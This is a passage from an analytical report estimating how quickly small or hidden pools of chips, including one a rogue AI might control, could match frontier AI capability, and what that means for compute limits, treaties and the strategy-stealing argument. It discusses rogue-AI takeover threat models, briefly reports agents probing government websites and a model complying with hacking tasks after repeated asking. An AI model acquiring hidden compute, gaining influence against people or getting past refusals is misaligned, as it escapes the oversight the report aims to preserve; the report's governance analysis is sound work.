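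The longer crossing times also depend on extrapolating the catch-up rate well beyond the evidence for it. The compute requirement has to fall 145-fold for 1,000 chips to match Grok 4, and 9,000-fold for 16 chips. The clearest comparison, between the two Alibaba models, showed an elevenfold fall. No measured rate covers a reduction of thousands of times from a frontier model, and some savings shrink in small training runs, so the times for 16 chips and for a gaming card are more likely to be too short than too long.

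If 16 chips followed the Chinchilla recipe of about 20 tokens per parameter, they could train a model with 21 billion parameters on 430 billion tokens in 100 days. To match today's frontier, that model would have to do everything that Grok 4 does. A model trained on the gaming card would have to do the same with 2.7 billion parameters and 54 billion tokens. Nothing known rules this out, but a formula that gives a date for it is weak evidence that it will happen.

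### How large the pools are

The pools in the table are round numbers. Published estimates exist for several kinds of hardware from which unsanctioned compute might come:

- Smuggled chips: in September 2026 Epoch AI found trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled into China via Malaysia.
- Volunteers' computers: Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins on donated machines, peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 operations a second, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).
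- Networks that pool machines to train AI: in December 2025 Epoch AI put the largest active one, Covenant AI's Templar, at 9 × 10^17 effective operations a second.
- Consumer graphics chips: manufacturers were making close to 100 million a year before November 2022, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*.

A rogue AI would have at most part of any of these resources, and nobody has shown that it could get even that. The figures still show which rows of the table deserve attention. Folding@home's peak, sustained for 100 days, would supply 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would be enough to match today's frontier after 1.4 years if compute requirements fell tenfold a year. At roughly $30,000 per H100, $3 billion buys about 100,000 chips, which could train Grok 4 in five months with today's methods if they were all in one data centre. Most of the other hardware is spread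 across many places, and chips in different places cannot simply pool their operations.

### Why scattered chips do not add up

In each training step, the chips process a batch of data, calculate how every parameter should change, and combine their results before starting the next batch. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* explains that chips in a data centre update one another several times a second. Chips connected only by the internet run into limits on memory, bandwidth and synchronisation.

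Memory limits the size of the model. The simplest way to share the work is to give each machine a complete copy of the model and a different portion of the data. Training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a gaming card with 32 GB can hold a model of about two billion parameters. With this method, a million such cards would process the data faster but couldn't train a larger model.

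Developers can avoid this by splitting the model between machines, which must then send each other intermediate results for every batch. The company Pluralis compressed those results up to 100-fold and trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way. According to Epoch AI, the method suits large models best, because doubling a model's width doubles the data sent between machines but quadruples the arithmetic, so the machines spend a smaller share of their time waiting for data.

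Bandwidth limits how often machines can combine their results. Links over the internet are 100 to 1,000 times slower than those inside a data centre, by the figures in Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms*. The time to exchange one update is roughly

2 × parameters × bits per parameter / link speed

where the 2 covers sending and receiving. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters at 32 bits each and a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second, that is about eight days. Training the model takes some 235,000 updates, so the run would last 5,000 years.

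In DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, each machine trains alone for up to 500 steps before the group combines the accumulated changes. This cuts traffic by up to 500-fold compared with combining changes after every step. Machines can reduce traffic further by rounding the changes to a few bits, or by sending only the largest ones and saving the rest for a later exchange.

These savings make training less efficient, because the copies of the model drift apart while the machines work separately. Going from one machine to eight with DiLoCo reduces performance as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. Extrapolating from this, Epoch AI estimates that 10,000 machines would need about six times as much compute as a single data centre to get the same result. In the crossing formula, dividing P by six adds 0.8 years if compute requirements fall tenfold a year, and 1.6 years if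 they fall threefold.

### The largest run over the internet

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe what they believe is the largest such run, which anyone with suitable hardware could join. The model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, so by the 6ND rule its training took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. That is a thousandth of Grok 4's training compute, and 1,000 H100s in one place could do the same training in two weeks.

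Each participant in the run needed at least eight Nvidia B200s, chips from the generation after the H100, which ruled out home computers. This was so that the whole model and everything that training has to store would fit on one machine. Up to 20 participants contributed to each round. They trained alone for 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging results, so the chips were computing 94.5 per cent of the time. For every 4,096 changes to the model, a participant sent only the 64 largest, rounded to two bits each, which made the messages more than 146 times smaller.

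The paper gives those timings for connections with at most 500 megabits a second of download speed, but its other numbers don't quite fit that limit. After compression, each participant's changes still come to about 2 GB, and each participant has to fetch them from up to 19 others. Downloading the resulting 37 GB would take ten minutes at 500 megabits a second. Doing it in 70 seconds would require about 4 gigabits a second, so the stated limit may have applied to each of a machine's eight chips. Either way, the run is better evidence about small data centres with good connections than about people's homes.

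The size of the network is similarly uncertain. The batch sizes and timings that Lidin and colleagues report imply that 20 participants performed about 8 × 10^16 useful operations a second, a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate for the same network, Templar. That is what 200 H100-equivalents would do at 40 per cent of full speed. Some work was also wasted, because on average 24 participants submitted results in each round and the system used those of only 17.

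The finished model performs about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in July 2023. On MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, it scored 67.1 per cent against Llama 2's 65.6, though it did worse on several other tests. Llama 2 took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, so the compute needed had fallen by less than half over two years and eight months. A tenfold yearly fall would have cut it more than 400-fold. Covenant AI was trying to prove that strangers could train a large model together, not to use as little compute as possible, and it trained mostly on ordinary web text. But the comparison is a warning that the catch-up rate describes the world's most efficient developers, and a group that manages to assemble the chips may be much less efficient.

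### Whether scattered training is catching up

Researchers keep finding ways to train models with less communication between machines. *SPICE* (November 2026) described a method in which machines exchange results with a few neighbours instead of the whole group. When communication was tightly limited, sending fewer changes to more neighbours trained a better model than sending more changes to fewer neighbours. Large networks are inefficient because quality falls as the number of copies of the model grows, and it fell less with this method. The method also kept much of its speed when links slowed temporarily.

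Reinforcement learning suits scattered machines better than pre-training does, because most of the work is running the model to generate attempts, and those attempts can come from a version of the model that is a few updates old. In INTELLECT-2, a run by the company Prime Intellect, more than 800 machines helped train a 32-billion-parameter model this way. The machines that generated attempts used four times as much compute as those that updated the model. But the company started from a model that Alibaba had already pre-trained, so the run did not include the part of training that is hardest to spread out.

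Epoch AI concludes that bandwidth is unlikely to limit the size of these runs soon, and the difficulty is getting enough people to contribute enough chips. The compute used in the largest of these runs has grown 600,000-fold since 2020, about 20-fold a year. Epoch AI thinks the networks could become 30 to 3,000 times larger, based on the size of Folding@home and of the hardware behind Bitcoin, but does not expect them to reach the frontier of training compute this decade.

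That forecast is for a moving frontier. The networks would reach a fixed level sooner, because their compute grows while the requirement falls. If C / P is 1,000, the requirement falls 10-fold a year (g = 10) and the networks grow 20-fold a year (r = 20), the crossing takes 1.3 years. But the 20-fold growth started from almost nothing and already seems to have slowed. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, from late 2024, used 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Covenant-72B used eight times as much about 15 months later, a growth rate of about fivefold a year. At that rate the crossing takes 1.8 years, and longer if the developers are as far from the most efficient methods as Covenant AI was.

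These methods help large actors as well as small ones. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes communities that train over the internet from large companies that train across several of their own sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines how a large company could do this, using 10 gigawatts at a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Slow communication hampers a company with its own fibre-optic cables much less than it hampers a network of strangers.

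### A pool that only has to run a model

For a pool that starts from a finished model, memory is the first constraint. The crossing formula works for memory too. If M is the memory that a model needs today, m is what the pool has, and the size of a model with a given capability falls by a factor of d each year, then

t = ln(M / m) / ln(d).

*The Closing Window* puts the parameters of the top open-weight models at about 1 TB. A gaming card has 32 GB of memory, and if half of that goes to the text the model is working on, 16 GB is left for parameters. The model would have to become 62 times smaller to fit. The densing law puts d, the factor by which the required size shrinks each year, at about 11, and Puri's RAND study puts it at about 10. At those rates, the wait would be 1.7 to 1.8 years. If d were only 3, it would be 3.8 years. Quantization can shorten the wait. If the 1 TB file stores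 each parameter in 8 bits, rounding to 4 bits halves its size immediately, which shortens the wait by about three and a half months when d is 10.

Epoch AI found a shorter lag of 6 to 12 months for a gaming card in August 2025, though the models the card matched may have been smaller than 1 TB. It seems fair to estimate that one card will match today's best open-weight models at reasoning and coding in six months to two years. One card may never match them at recalling obscure facts, because small models are not getting better at storing those.

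Sixteen H100s can already hold a 1 TB model, since they have 1,280 GB of memory between them. *The Closing Window* argues that governments should stop dangerous models from being trained at all, because training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips but running one takes only a few. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to watch every cluster able to run it, and nobody knows how to verify that a developer has deleted every copy.

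Running a published model is quicker than training one only because somebody else does the training. The 32-billion-parameter model in the previous section would take nearly four months to train on 1,000 H100s. If developers stopped publishing such models, people with a gaming card would be left with the best one already released.

### What happens to fixed legal limits

Some laws and proposed treaties regulate AI models by training compute. If a limit stays at K operations, then after t years a developer who obeys it can reach the capability that takes K × g^t today. For a cap of 10^24 FLOP:

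| Catch-up rate | What the cap allows after three years, in today's FLOP | Years until it allows a model as capable as Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.7 × 10^25 | 5.7 |
| 10× | 10^27 | 2.7 |
| 20× | 8 × 10^27 | 2.1 |
| 60× | 2.2 × 10^29 | 1.5 |

If compute requirements fall tenfold a year, a model that would take twice Grok 4's compute today could be trained legally within three years under an unchanged cap of 10^24 FLOP. To keep the permitted capability constant, regulators would have to cut the cap to 10^23 FLOP after one year and 10^22 after two.

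Existing law has no such adjustment. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and its developer must assess that risk and report serious incidents. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the Act lets regulators update the threshold but gives no formula for doing so. The United States required reporting based on compute from October 2023 until January 2025, when an executive order revoked the requirement. Ansari adds that all such rules have relied on developers to report their own compute, with no independent way to check.

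The European threshold also faces pressure to rise. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise it to 10^26 FLOP, because frontier training runs keep growing and a fixed threshold catches more models every year. Extrapolating from current trends, Epoch AI expects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A single threshold cannot both pick out the few leading developers and mark a fixed level of danger. Raising it would spare regulators from supervising models that are no longer exceptional, but the models it exempts would become more capable each year as the compute needed for a given capability falls.

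*Distributed and Decentralised Training* warns that low-communication training also makes it more feasible for a developer to divide a run into pieces that each look too small to regulate, though it is uncertain how likely anyone is to try.

### A treaty designed around the problem

Draft treaties usually set lower limits than laws do, as *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) found in a review of such proposals. The most detailed one comes from MIRI, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Its main limits are:

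| Activity | Limit | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training a new model | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Owning a cluster of chips | Above 16 H100-equivalents or 1,280 GB of memory | Must be in a declared, monitored site |

The limits on hardware help enforce the limits on training. Sixteen H100s working at 50 per cent of full speed on 8-bit numbers would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP but two years to reach 10^24. Someone with that many unmonitored chips could therefore do small training runs easily, but a prohibited run would be impractically slow.

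Algorithmic progress would undo this arrangement, because the smallest cluster that could train a model of a given capability shrinks as fast as the compute requirement falls. Scher and colleagues use the old estimate that the requirement falls threefold a year. Even at that rate, a limit of 16 H100s would have to drop to a single chip within two and a half years to give the same protection. At tenfold a year, it would have to drop that far within 14 months. Scher and colleagues already expect clusters of fewer than about 100 chips to be hard to find, so inspectors could not enforce the limit as it fell. Eventually governments would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable and perhaps impossible.

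The draft therefore restricts research as well. Article VIII covers methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, decentralised training that would work outside monitored sites, and better AI chips and ways of making them. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted. Approved training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP could use only techniques on an official list. In an emergency, a technical body could tighten the limits on training, hardware and research at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it.

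Restricting research is the most contentious part of the proposal, and Scher and colleagues say it is normally a bad idea. They support it here partly because progress is uneven. The Transformer alone reduced the compute needed 7.2-fold, according to one earlier estimate, and another such discovery might leave no time to lower the limits. They think the restrictions could be enforced because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research. But Barnett found in an earlier survey of innovations that good ideas can come from small experiments, and verifying that nobody is working on such ideas seems much harder than counting chips.

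The treaty would also slow progress in ways that the table above does not include. The catch-up rate was measured while frontier developers were spending more on experiments each year and training better models for others to learn from. If every country obeyed a cap of 10^24 FLOP, developers would stop producing stronger models to distill from, and nobody could confirm that a method works in very large runs. A global cap would therefore probably remain effective for longer than the tenfold rate implies, even without a ban on research. The same is not true of the European threshold, because it does not stop anyone from training larger models.

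In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Peter Barnett, who co-wrote the draft, examines how governments might lose the option of such a treaty before they decide whether they want it. The paper classes continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can take back a published method, and the spread of chips and of decentralised training as difficult to reverse. Barnett thinks limits on compute would be unworkable if one consumer card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. By the crossing formula, a card could train a model as capable as Grok 4 after 5.8 years if compute requirements fall tenfold a year, or after 12 years if they fall threefold a year, but nobody knows how capable a model would have to be, relative to Grok 4, to be that dangerous.

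Because no one can identify the point of no return in advance, Barnett recommends early measures that leave open whether to halt AI development. Governments would track existing chips, keep chip production concentrated in a few places, develop ways to verify what chips are doing, and require developers to report their models' capabilities. These measures are far less burdensome than a halt, and most would be useful even to a government that never wanted a halt. However, they do not slow algorithmic progress. Barnett expects that governments would need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months, and that such restrictions would be far less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves.

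## How the gap changes as the frontier keeps moving

The crossing times in the previous section are for a frontier that stays where it is today. By the time a small pool of chips reaches today's frontier, the companies with the most chips will have moved past it.

### Two effects of falling costs

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this with a simple model. A developer who invests i dollars in training gets a model with performance

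p = f_a(f_h(i))

where f_h converts dollars into operations and f_a converts operations into performance. Chips get cheaper and algorithms get better, so both functions rise over time. This has an access effect: a given performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard set of pictures cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. It also has a performance effect, which is that the same money buys a better model. On a graph of performance against investment, the two effects are a single shift of the curve, read sideways or upwards.

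Suppose a large company, a small company and an individual all benefit from this shift. The large company is the first to train a model with some dangerous capability X. The small company can do so later, and eventually the individual can too. But by the time the small company has X, the large one may have an even more dangerous capability, Y, and so keep its lead even as X spreads. Heim and Pilz's *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* calls the interval between a leader's discovery of a capability and its spread to many others the critical period, because governments and developers have that time to prepare.

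The model assumes that everyone's spending stays constant, that everyone gets the same improvements, and that nobody uses an AI model that somebody else trained. Pilz and his co-authors acknowledge that none of these assumptions is true, and each departure from them predictably widens or narrows the gap.

The leader can also lose its advantage if performance has a ceiling, even when all three assumptions hold. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so further improvement has little value. The ceiling may also be practical. For example, a voice-controlled device that recognises 20 commands gains nothing from a larger vocabulary. Near a ceiling, the performance effect fades while the access effect continues, so smaller developers catch up. Sharply diminishing returns to compute would have much the same result. But a leader at the ceiling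 would still have more chips and could run more copies.

Zero-sum competition has the opposite effect, because a slightly better model can take most of the winnings. Pilz and colleagues cite trading, where a tiny speed advantage is profitable, and lawsuits. They distinguish this from winner-takes-all effects, in which a company keeps its customers through habit, integration with its other products or economies of scale even after its models are no longer better. This kind of lock-in helps little against a rogue AI, which isn't competing for customers. A contest between an attacker and a defender over the same computer network is closer to the zero-sum case, although having the better model doesn't guarantee that the defender wins.

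### The ratio and the lag

When both sides have the same methods, improvements in them cancel out of the ratio of effective compute, which then depends only on chips. Suppose a large holder's L chips grow by a factor of s each year and a small pool's U chips by a factor of r. After t years the ratio is

(L / U) × (s / r)^t

If both sides add chips at the same rate, it never changes.

The lag does depend on efficiency. If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, the time the small pool needs to reach the effective compute that the large holder has today is

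lag = ln(L / U) / (ln g + ln r)

which is the crossing formula applied to two stocks of chips. Take SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and a pool of 1,000 that grows 1.5-fold a year. The ratio is 1,500, and its logarithm is 7.31. If efficiency grows threefold a year,

lag = 7.31 / (1.10 + 0.41) = 4.9 years

and if it grows tenfold,

lag = 7.31 / (2.30 + 0.41) = 2.7 years.

Faster progress shortens the lag by more than two years but leaves the ratio at 1,500. Similarly, two runners who stay a kilometre apart are separated by less time when they both run faster.

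The compute gap can be converted into a capability gap. Ho and colleagues estimated that capability on their scale rises by 0.168 units for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute. A 1,500-fold advantage would therefore correspond to 0.168 × 7.31, or 1.2 units, at either rate of progress. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart on that scale, so the pool's best model would trail the frontier by somewhat more than GPT-4 trails GPT-5. This assumes the relationship holds over a 1,500-fold range, which nobody has checked.

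The large holder is as far ahead in a direct contest as before, but owners who need time to prepare for a dangerous capability have lost almost half of that time.

### What widens the ratio

The ratio has changed because the leaders add chips faster than almost anyone else. Suppose the compute in frontier training runs keeps growing fivefold a year while the small pool grows 1.5-fold. The table gives the ratio at different dates, and how long after each date the pool would match that date's frontier.

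| Frontier to match | Ratio at that date | Lag if g = 3 | Lag if g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 1,500 | 4.9 years | 2.7 years |
| One year from now | 5,000 | 5.7 years | 3.1 years |
| Two years from now | 17,000 | 6.5 years | 3.6 years |
| Three years from now | 56,000 | 7.3 years | 4.0 years |

The pool improves every year but falls further behind the frontier. At tenfold efficiency growth, it takes nearly a year and a half to match each year of frontier progress. Fivefold compute growth may not last, since the world's stock of AI chips grew only 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. At that rate, the lag in the table's bottom-right cell would be 3.3 years.

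Better methods may lead the leaders to buy more chips, because they make a large training run more worthwhile and because cheaper AI services attract more use. In early 2025, many commentators expected the leaders to buy fewer chips after the Chinese company DeepSeek matched or beat a leading Meta model with about a tenth of the training compute. Epoch AI argued the opposite, because spending on AI compute had risen more than a thousandfold while algorithms were improving quickly. Most of DeepSeek's new techniques should also help in the largest runs, so they gave the leaders a reason to scale up, whereas distillation mostly widens access.

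The history of ordinary computing is a reason for caution about assuming that the leaders' compute advantage will keep growing. Spending on computers rose to about 1 per cent of GDP by 2000 and then fell below that share, although computers kept getting cheaper. People with one good phone had little use for a second. Epoch AI expects AI to escape this pattern if it can replace human labour on a large scale. If it can't, the leaders' purchases will slow and the ratio will stop growing, though the leaders will still have the chips they bought.

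Secrecy also widens the ratio, because better methods cancel out only when both sides have them. OpenAI published the design and training methods of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing about those of GPT-4 in 2023. If the small pool gets every new method six months late and efficiency grows tenfold a year, the leader's methods are always about 3.2 times as efficient. The effective ratio then rises from 1,500 to about 4,700, and the lag grows by five months.

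Six months is a plausible delay. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI notes that a small team of academics nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, sometimes with several times less training compute. But a follower that learns a method on the day of release still has to train a model with it, which may take three months. The leaders also get ideas from published papers and from researchers they hire from companies and universities with fewer chips.

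Gains that grow with scale could have a larger effect. The Transformer's saving over the older LSTM design grew about 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in the size of the run. If researchers found another design with the same property, a run 1,500 times larger would get about 17 times the saving, and the effective ratio would rise from 1,500 to about 25,000. Nobody knows whether such a design exists. Some improvements favour small runs instead, as the experiments on filtered training data suggest.

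The leaders can also use their models to do AI research, with better models and more chips to run them on. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that the benefit was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected this to change within a few years. METR's November report on faster progress inside Anthropic suggests that it may have changed already. If one company's private methods improved 20-fold a year while everyone else's improved tenfold, its effective advantage would double every year even if it bought no more chips. The company would keep this advantage only while its methods stayed secret.

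### What narrows it

Distillation helps followers more than leaders, because a leader has no stronger model to learn from. Epoch AI gives percentage scores on two mathematics tests and one science test for versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
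| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The largest student keeps most of the teacher's ability, while the smallest loses much of it except on the easier mathematics test. About 4 billion tokens of R1's output are enough for this kind of training. By the 6ND rule, training a 32-billion-parameter student on that much text takes 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP, which eight H100s could do in under three days. Alibaba had already done the pre-training, which took far more compute.

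Distillation's savings across all of a model's abilities are less clear. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation can shrink a tenfold compute disadvantage several-fold but not eliminate it. Followers also improve in other ways. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, argues that distillation contributed at most a small part of the strength of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026. It credits Moonshot with scaling up known ingredients well, including data, model design and training environments.

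Leaders can also narrow the gap by slowing down. In the 2025 version of their paper, Pilz and colleagues warn that this could happen if frontier developers put safety ahead of new capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning in August, and a longer hold on its largest planned run. In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed US government websites.

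Short pauses at the frontier do little to help a small pool catch up. At tenfold efficiency growth, the pool of 1,000 chips increases its effective compute 15-fold a year. If the frontier stopped advancing for two weeks, the ratio would fall from 1,500 to about 1,350, and after a year it would fall to 100. Both figures exaggerate the effect, since one company's pause does not stop the others, and a company that pauses training keeps its chips. For a well-equipped competitor only a few months behind, though, two weeks is a noticeable part of the gap.

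### How far behind open-weight models are

Every calculation so far assumes that whoever controls the small pool trains their own model. If they can download one instead, the relevant lag is between the best closed model and the best open-weight model. Researchers usually measure this lag by how long ago closed models first reached the level of today's best open-weight model.

Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models trail the frontier with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking ability and released its first public results in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of Epoch AI's index that covers only hacking. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months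 behind* reports an estimate by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, based on METR's time horizons. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) gives the newest figure.

| Source | What it compares | Period or date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Many benchmarks | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Many benchmarks | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
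| AISI | Hacking | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Length of task | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly from photographs | September 2026 | 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Scores of Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | 3 months |

The low figures are probably a little too low. Epoch AI's method counts an open-weight model as having caught up unless the closed model is better by a statistically significant margin. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's score to be strictly higher, the estimated lag rose from four months to six. The size of the gap also suggests a longer lag. It averaged 8 points in early 2026, which is about seven months of progress at the 14 points a year that Epoch AI finds the frontier has risen since September 2024. Open-weight models also do worse on private tests, and closed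 developers sometimes don't release their best models.

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network in a 32-step exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI gives the second result less weight because it has few such exercises and they have no active defenders. But a rogue AI would need to sustain long attacks, so the longer lag may be more relevant.

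It isn't clear whether the gap in hacking is closing. AISI's figures fell between 2025 and mid-2026, but Barry's later figure is near the top of AISI's newer range, and the tests are different. AISI also warned that its result does not predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jump made in April by two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2 and found that it probably had the strongest hacking ability of any open-weight model at its release but was significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

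Mozilla calculates that the length of task open-weight models can do doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open-weight models would take the lead in about a year. That is a reason to distrust the extrapolation, since much of what helps followers catch up cannot take them past the leader. Mozilla also campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy. The size of the gap also depends heavily on the model. By Raschka's figures, Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind, nearly twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

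### Why the measured lag is so much shorter

The calculated lag of 2.7 years looks forward, to when the pool will match today's frontier. The measured lags look backward, so a fair comparison needs the date at which the frontier had the pool's present effective compute. If frontier compute has grown fivefold a year and efficiency tenfold, that was

ln(1,500) / (ln 10 + ln 5) = 1.9 years ago.

With threefold efficiency growth it was 2.7 years ago. Either figure is several times the measured lag of three to seven months.

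Most of the difference arises because companies that publish strong models have far more than a 1,500th of the leaders' compute. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about an eleventh of Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5, which came out less than six months earlier. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on the index and GPT-5 scored 150, a difference well within the margin of error.

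For a tenfold disadvantage, the same formula gives a lag of seven months. If distillation shrinks the disadvantage to threefold, the lag is a little over three months. These are close to the measured values. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, though the gap has ranged from four to 14 months. The agreement is encouraging but not strong evidence, because the inputs are very uncertain. With threefold efficiency growth, for example, the tenfold disadvantage would give a lag of ten months.

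Kimi K2.5 is also evidence that 1.9 years is too long for a pool with very good methods. A thousand H100s would need only five and a half months to perform as many operations as its training used. The calculation assumed that the leader puts all 1.5 million chips into a single training run, but at 40 per cent of full speed those chips could have done GPT-5's training in about 31 hours. Leaders spread their compute over research, customers and many models, so the compute ratio between actual training runs has been far smaller than the ratio between stocks of chips. But Moonshot probably had more researchers, data and compute for experiments than the operators of a hidden pool of 1,000 chips would have.

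Within hours of Moonshot or Z.ai publishing a model's weights, the owner of a small pool of chips can have a copy of the model that the company trained in its data centre. As long as the pool's chips can run the model, they don't affect how good it is. AISI points out that a developer that has released weights can no longer withdraw the model, monitor its use or ban users, and that anyone with the weights can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but it complied after being asked again a few times.

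Running the model still takes hardware. The published file for Kimi K3 is about 1.56 TB, and Mozilla's recommended setup for running it uses at least 64 chips. Tom's Hardware reports that, on Mozilla's chart, the best open-weight model that fits on one server is 10 points below the top model, and the best that fits on one chip is 23 points below. A pool of 1,000 H100s could run the largest open-weight models, so its models would be only months behind the frontier in quality, but it would have 1/1,500 of Colossus 2's capacity to run copies.

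Epoch AI notes that companies often change their minds about releasing open models. Meta championed them in 2024 but had moved towards closed models by early 2026, while Baidu moved from closed to open models after DeepSeek's success. If every leading developer closed its models, actors with small pools of compute would fall another month behind with each month of frontier progress, until they could train something better than the last open models.

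## What a compute advantage is worth against a rogue AI

The protection given by a 1,500-fold compute advantage, like that of Colossus 2 over a pool of 1,000 H100s, depends on what the rogue AI is trying to do. The AI is at a severe disadvantage if it has to outcompete other people's AI systems for money or influence, but that may hardly matter if it only has to release one pathogen.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

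The reassuring argument in the first section was that owning most of the chips would keep people safe. This depends on a premise that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano stated in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The premise is that for any strategy an unaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with people's, could use to gain influence over the long-run future, people with similar resources have a comparable strategy that would gain them about as much. Christiano means flexible influence, such as money, machines or political power, which is useful for almost any goal.

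The name "strategy-stealing" comes from an argument about games. Suppose the second player at noughts and crosses had a strategy that always won. The first player could put a mark anywhere, since an extra mark never hurts, and then follow that strategy as if playing second. Both players would win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy. The real world is not so symmetrical, but a similar idea applies there: whatever works for a rogue AI should also work for somebody else with the same resources.

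Suppose that people and the AI systems loyal to them control 99 per cent of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1 per cent. The people could divide into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI, and each group could copy the AI's strategy. Each group should expect to do as well as the AI, so people should expect to keep 99 per cent of the influence. With a 1,500-fold advantage, they would expect to keep more than 99.9 per cent. They could do better still by cooperating to shut the AI down.

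That conclusion is about final shares of influence, but a rogue AI could kill a great many people without gaining a large share. So even if the assumption is exactly true, it doesn't rule out a catastrophe.

It may well not be true. Christiano lists a number of ways in which it could fail, including these:

| Where the sides differ | Why a rogue AI might get more from the same resources |
|---|---|
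| Alignment | People may be unable to build an AI that pursues their goals as capably as the rogue AI pursues its own |
| Institutions | Companies and governments tend to drift towards goals that are easy to measure |
| Fragility | People need food, clean air and working hospitals, and an AI does not |
| Persuasion | Some goals are easier to argue for, and clever arguments can change what people want |
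| Bargaining | A side that cares less about destruction can make more credible threats |
| Recklessness | A rogue AI may accept a risk of disaster that people would pay a lot to avoid |
| Unity | Copies of one AI may all want the same thing, while people have to negotiate |

Extra chips can make up for some of these differences. If poor coordination halves the value of the defenders' work, doubling their compute restores it. But no number of chips makes people immune to a virus, so extra chips can't make up for human fragility.

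In reply to Christiano's post, the researcher Wei Dai argued that people can copy a strategy only if they understand it, and that a rogue AI's strategy may be too subtle for them. He added that an AI that defers to its users would be held back by their mistakes, while a rogue AI would not. Christiano answered that users need not work out the strategy themselves. They could tell their AI to make money and keep them in control of it, or to acquire influence that they can use later.

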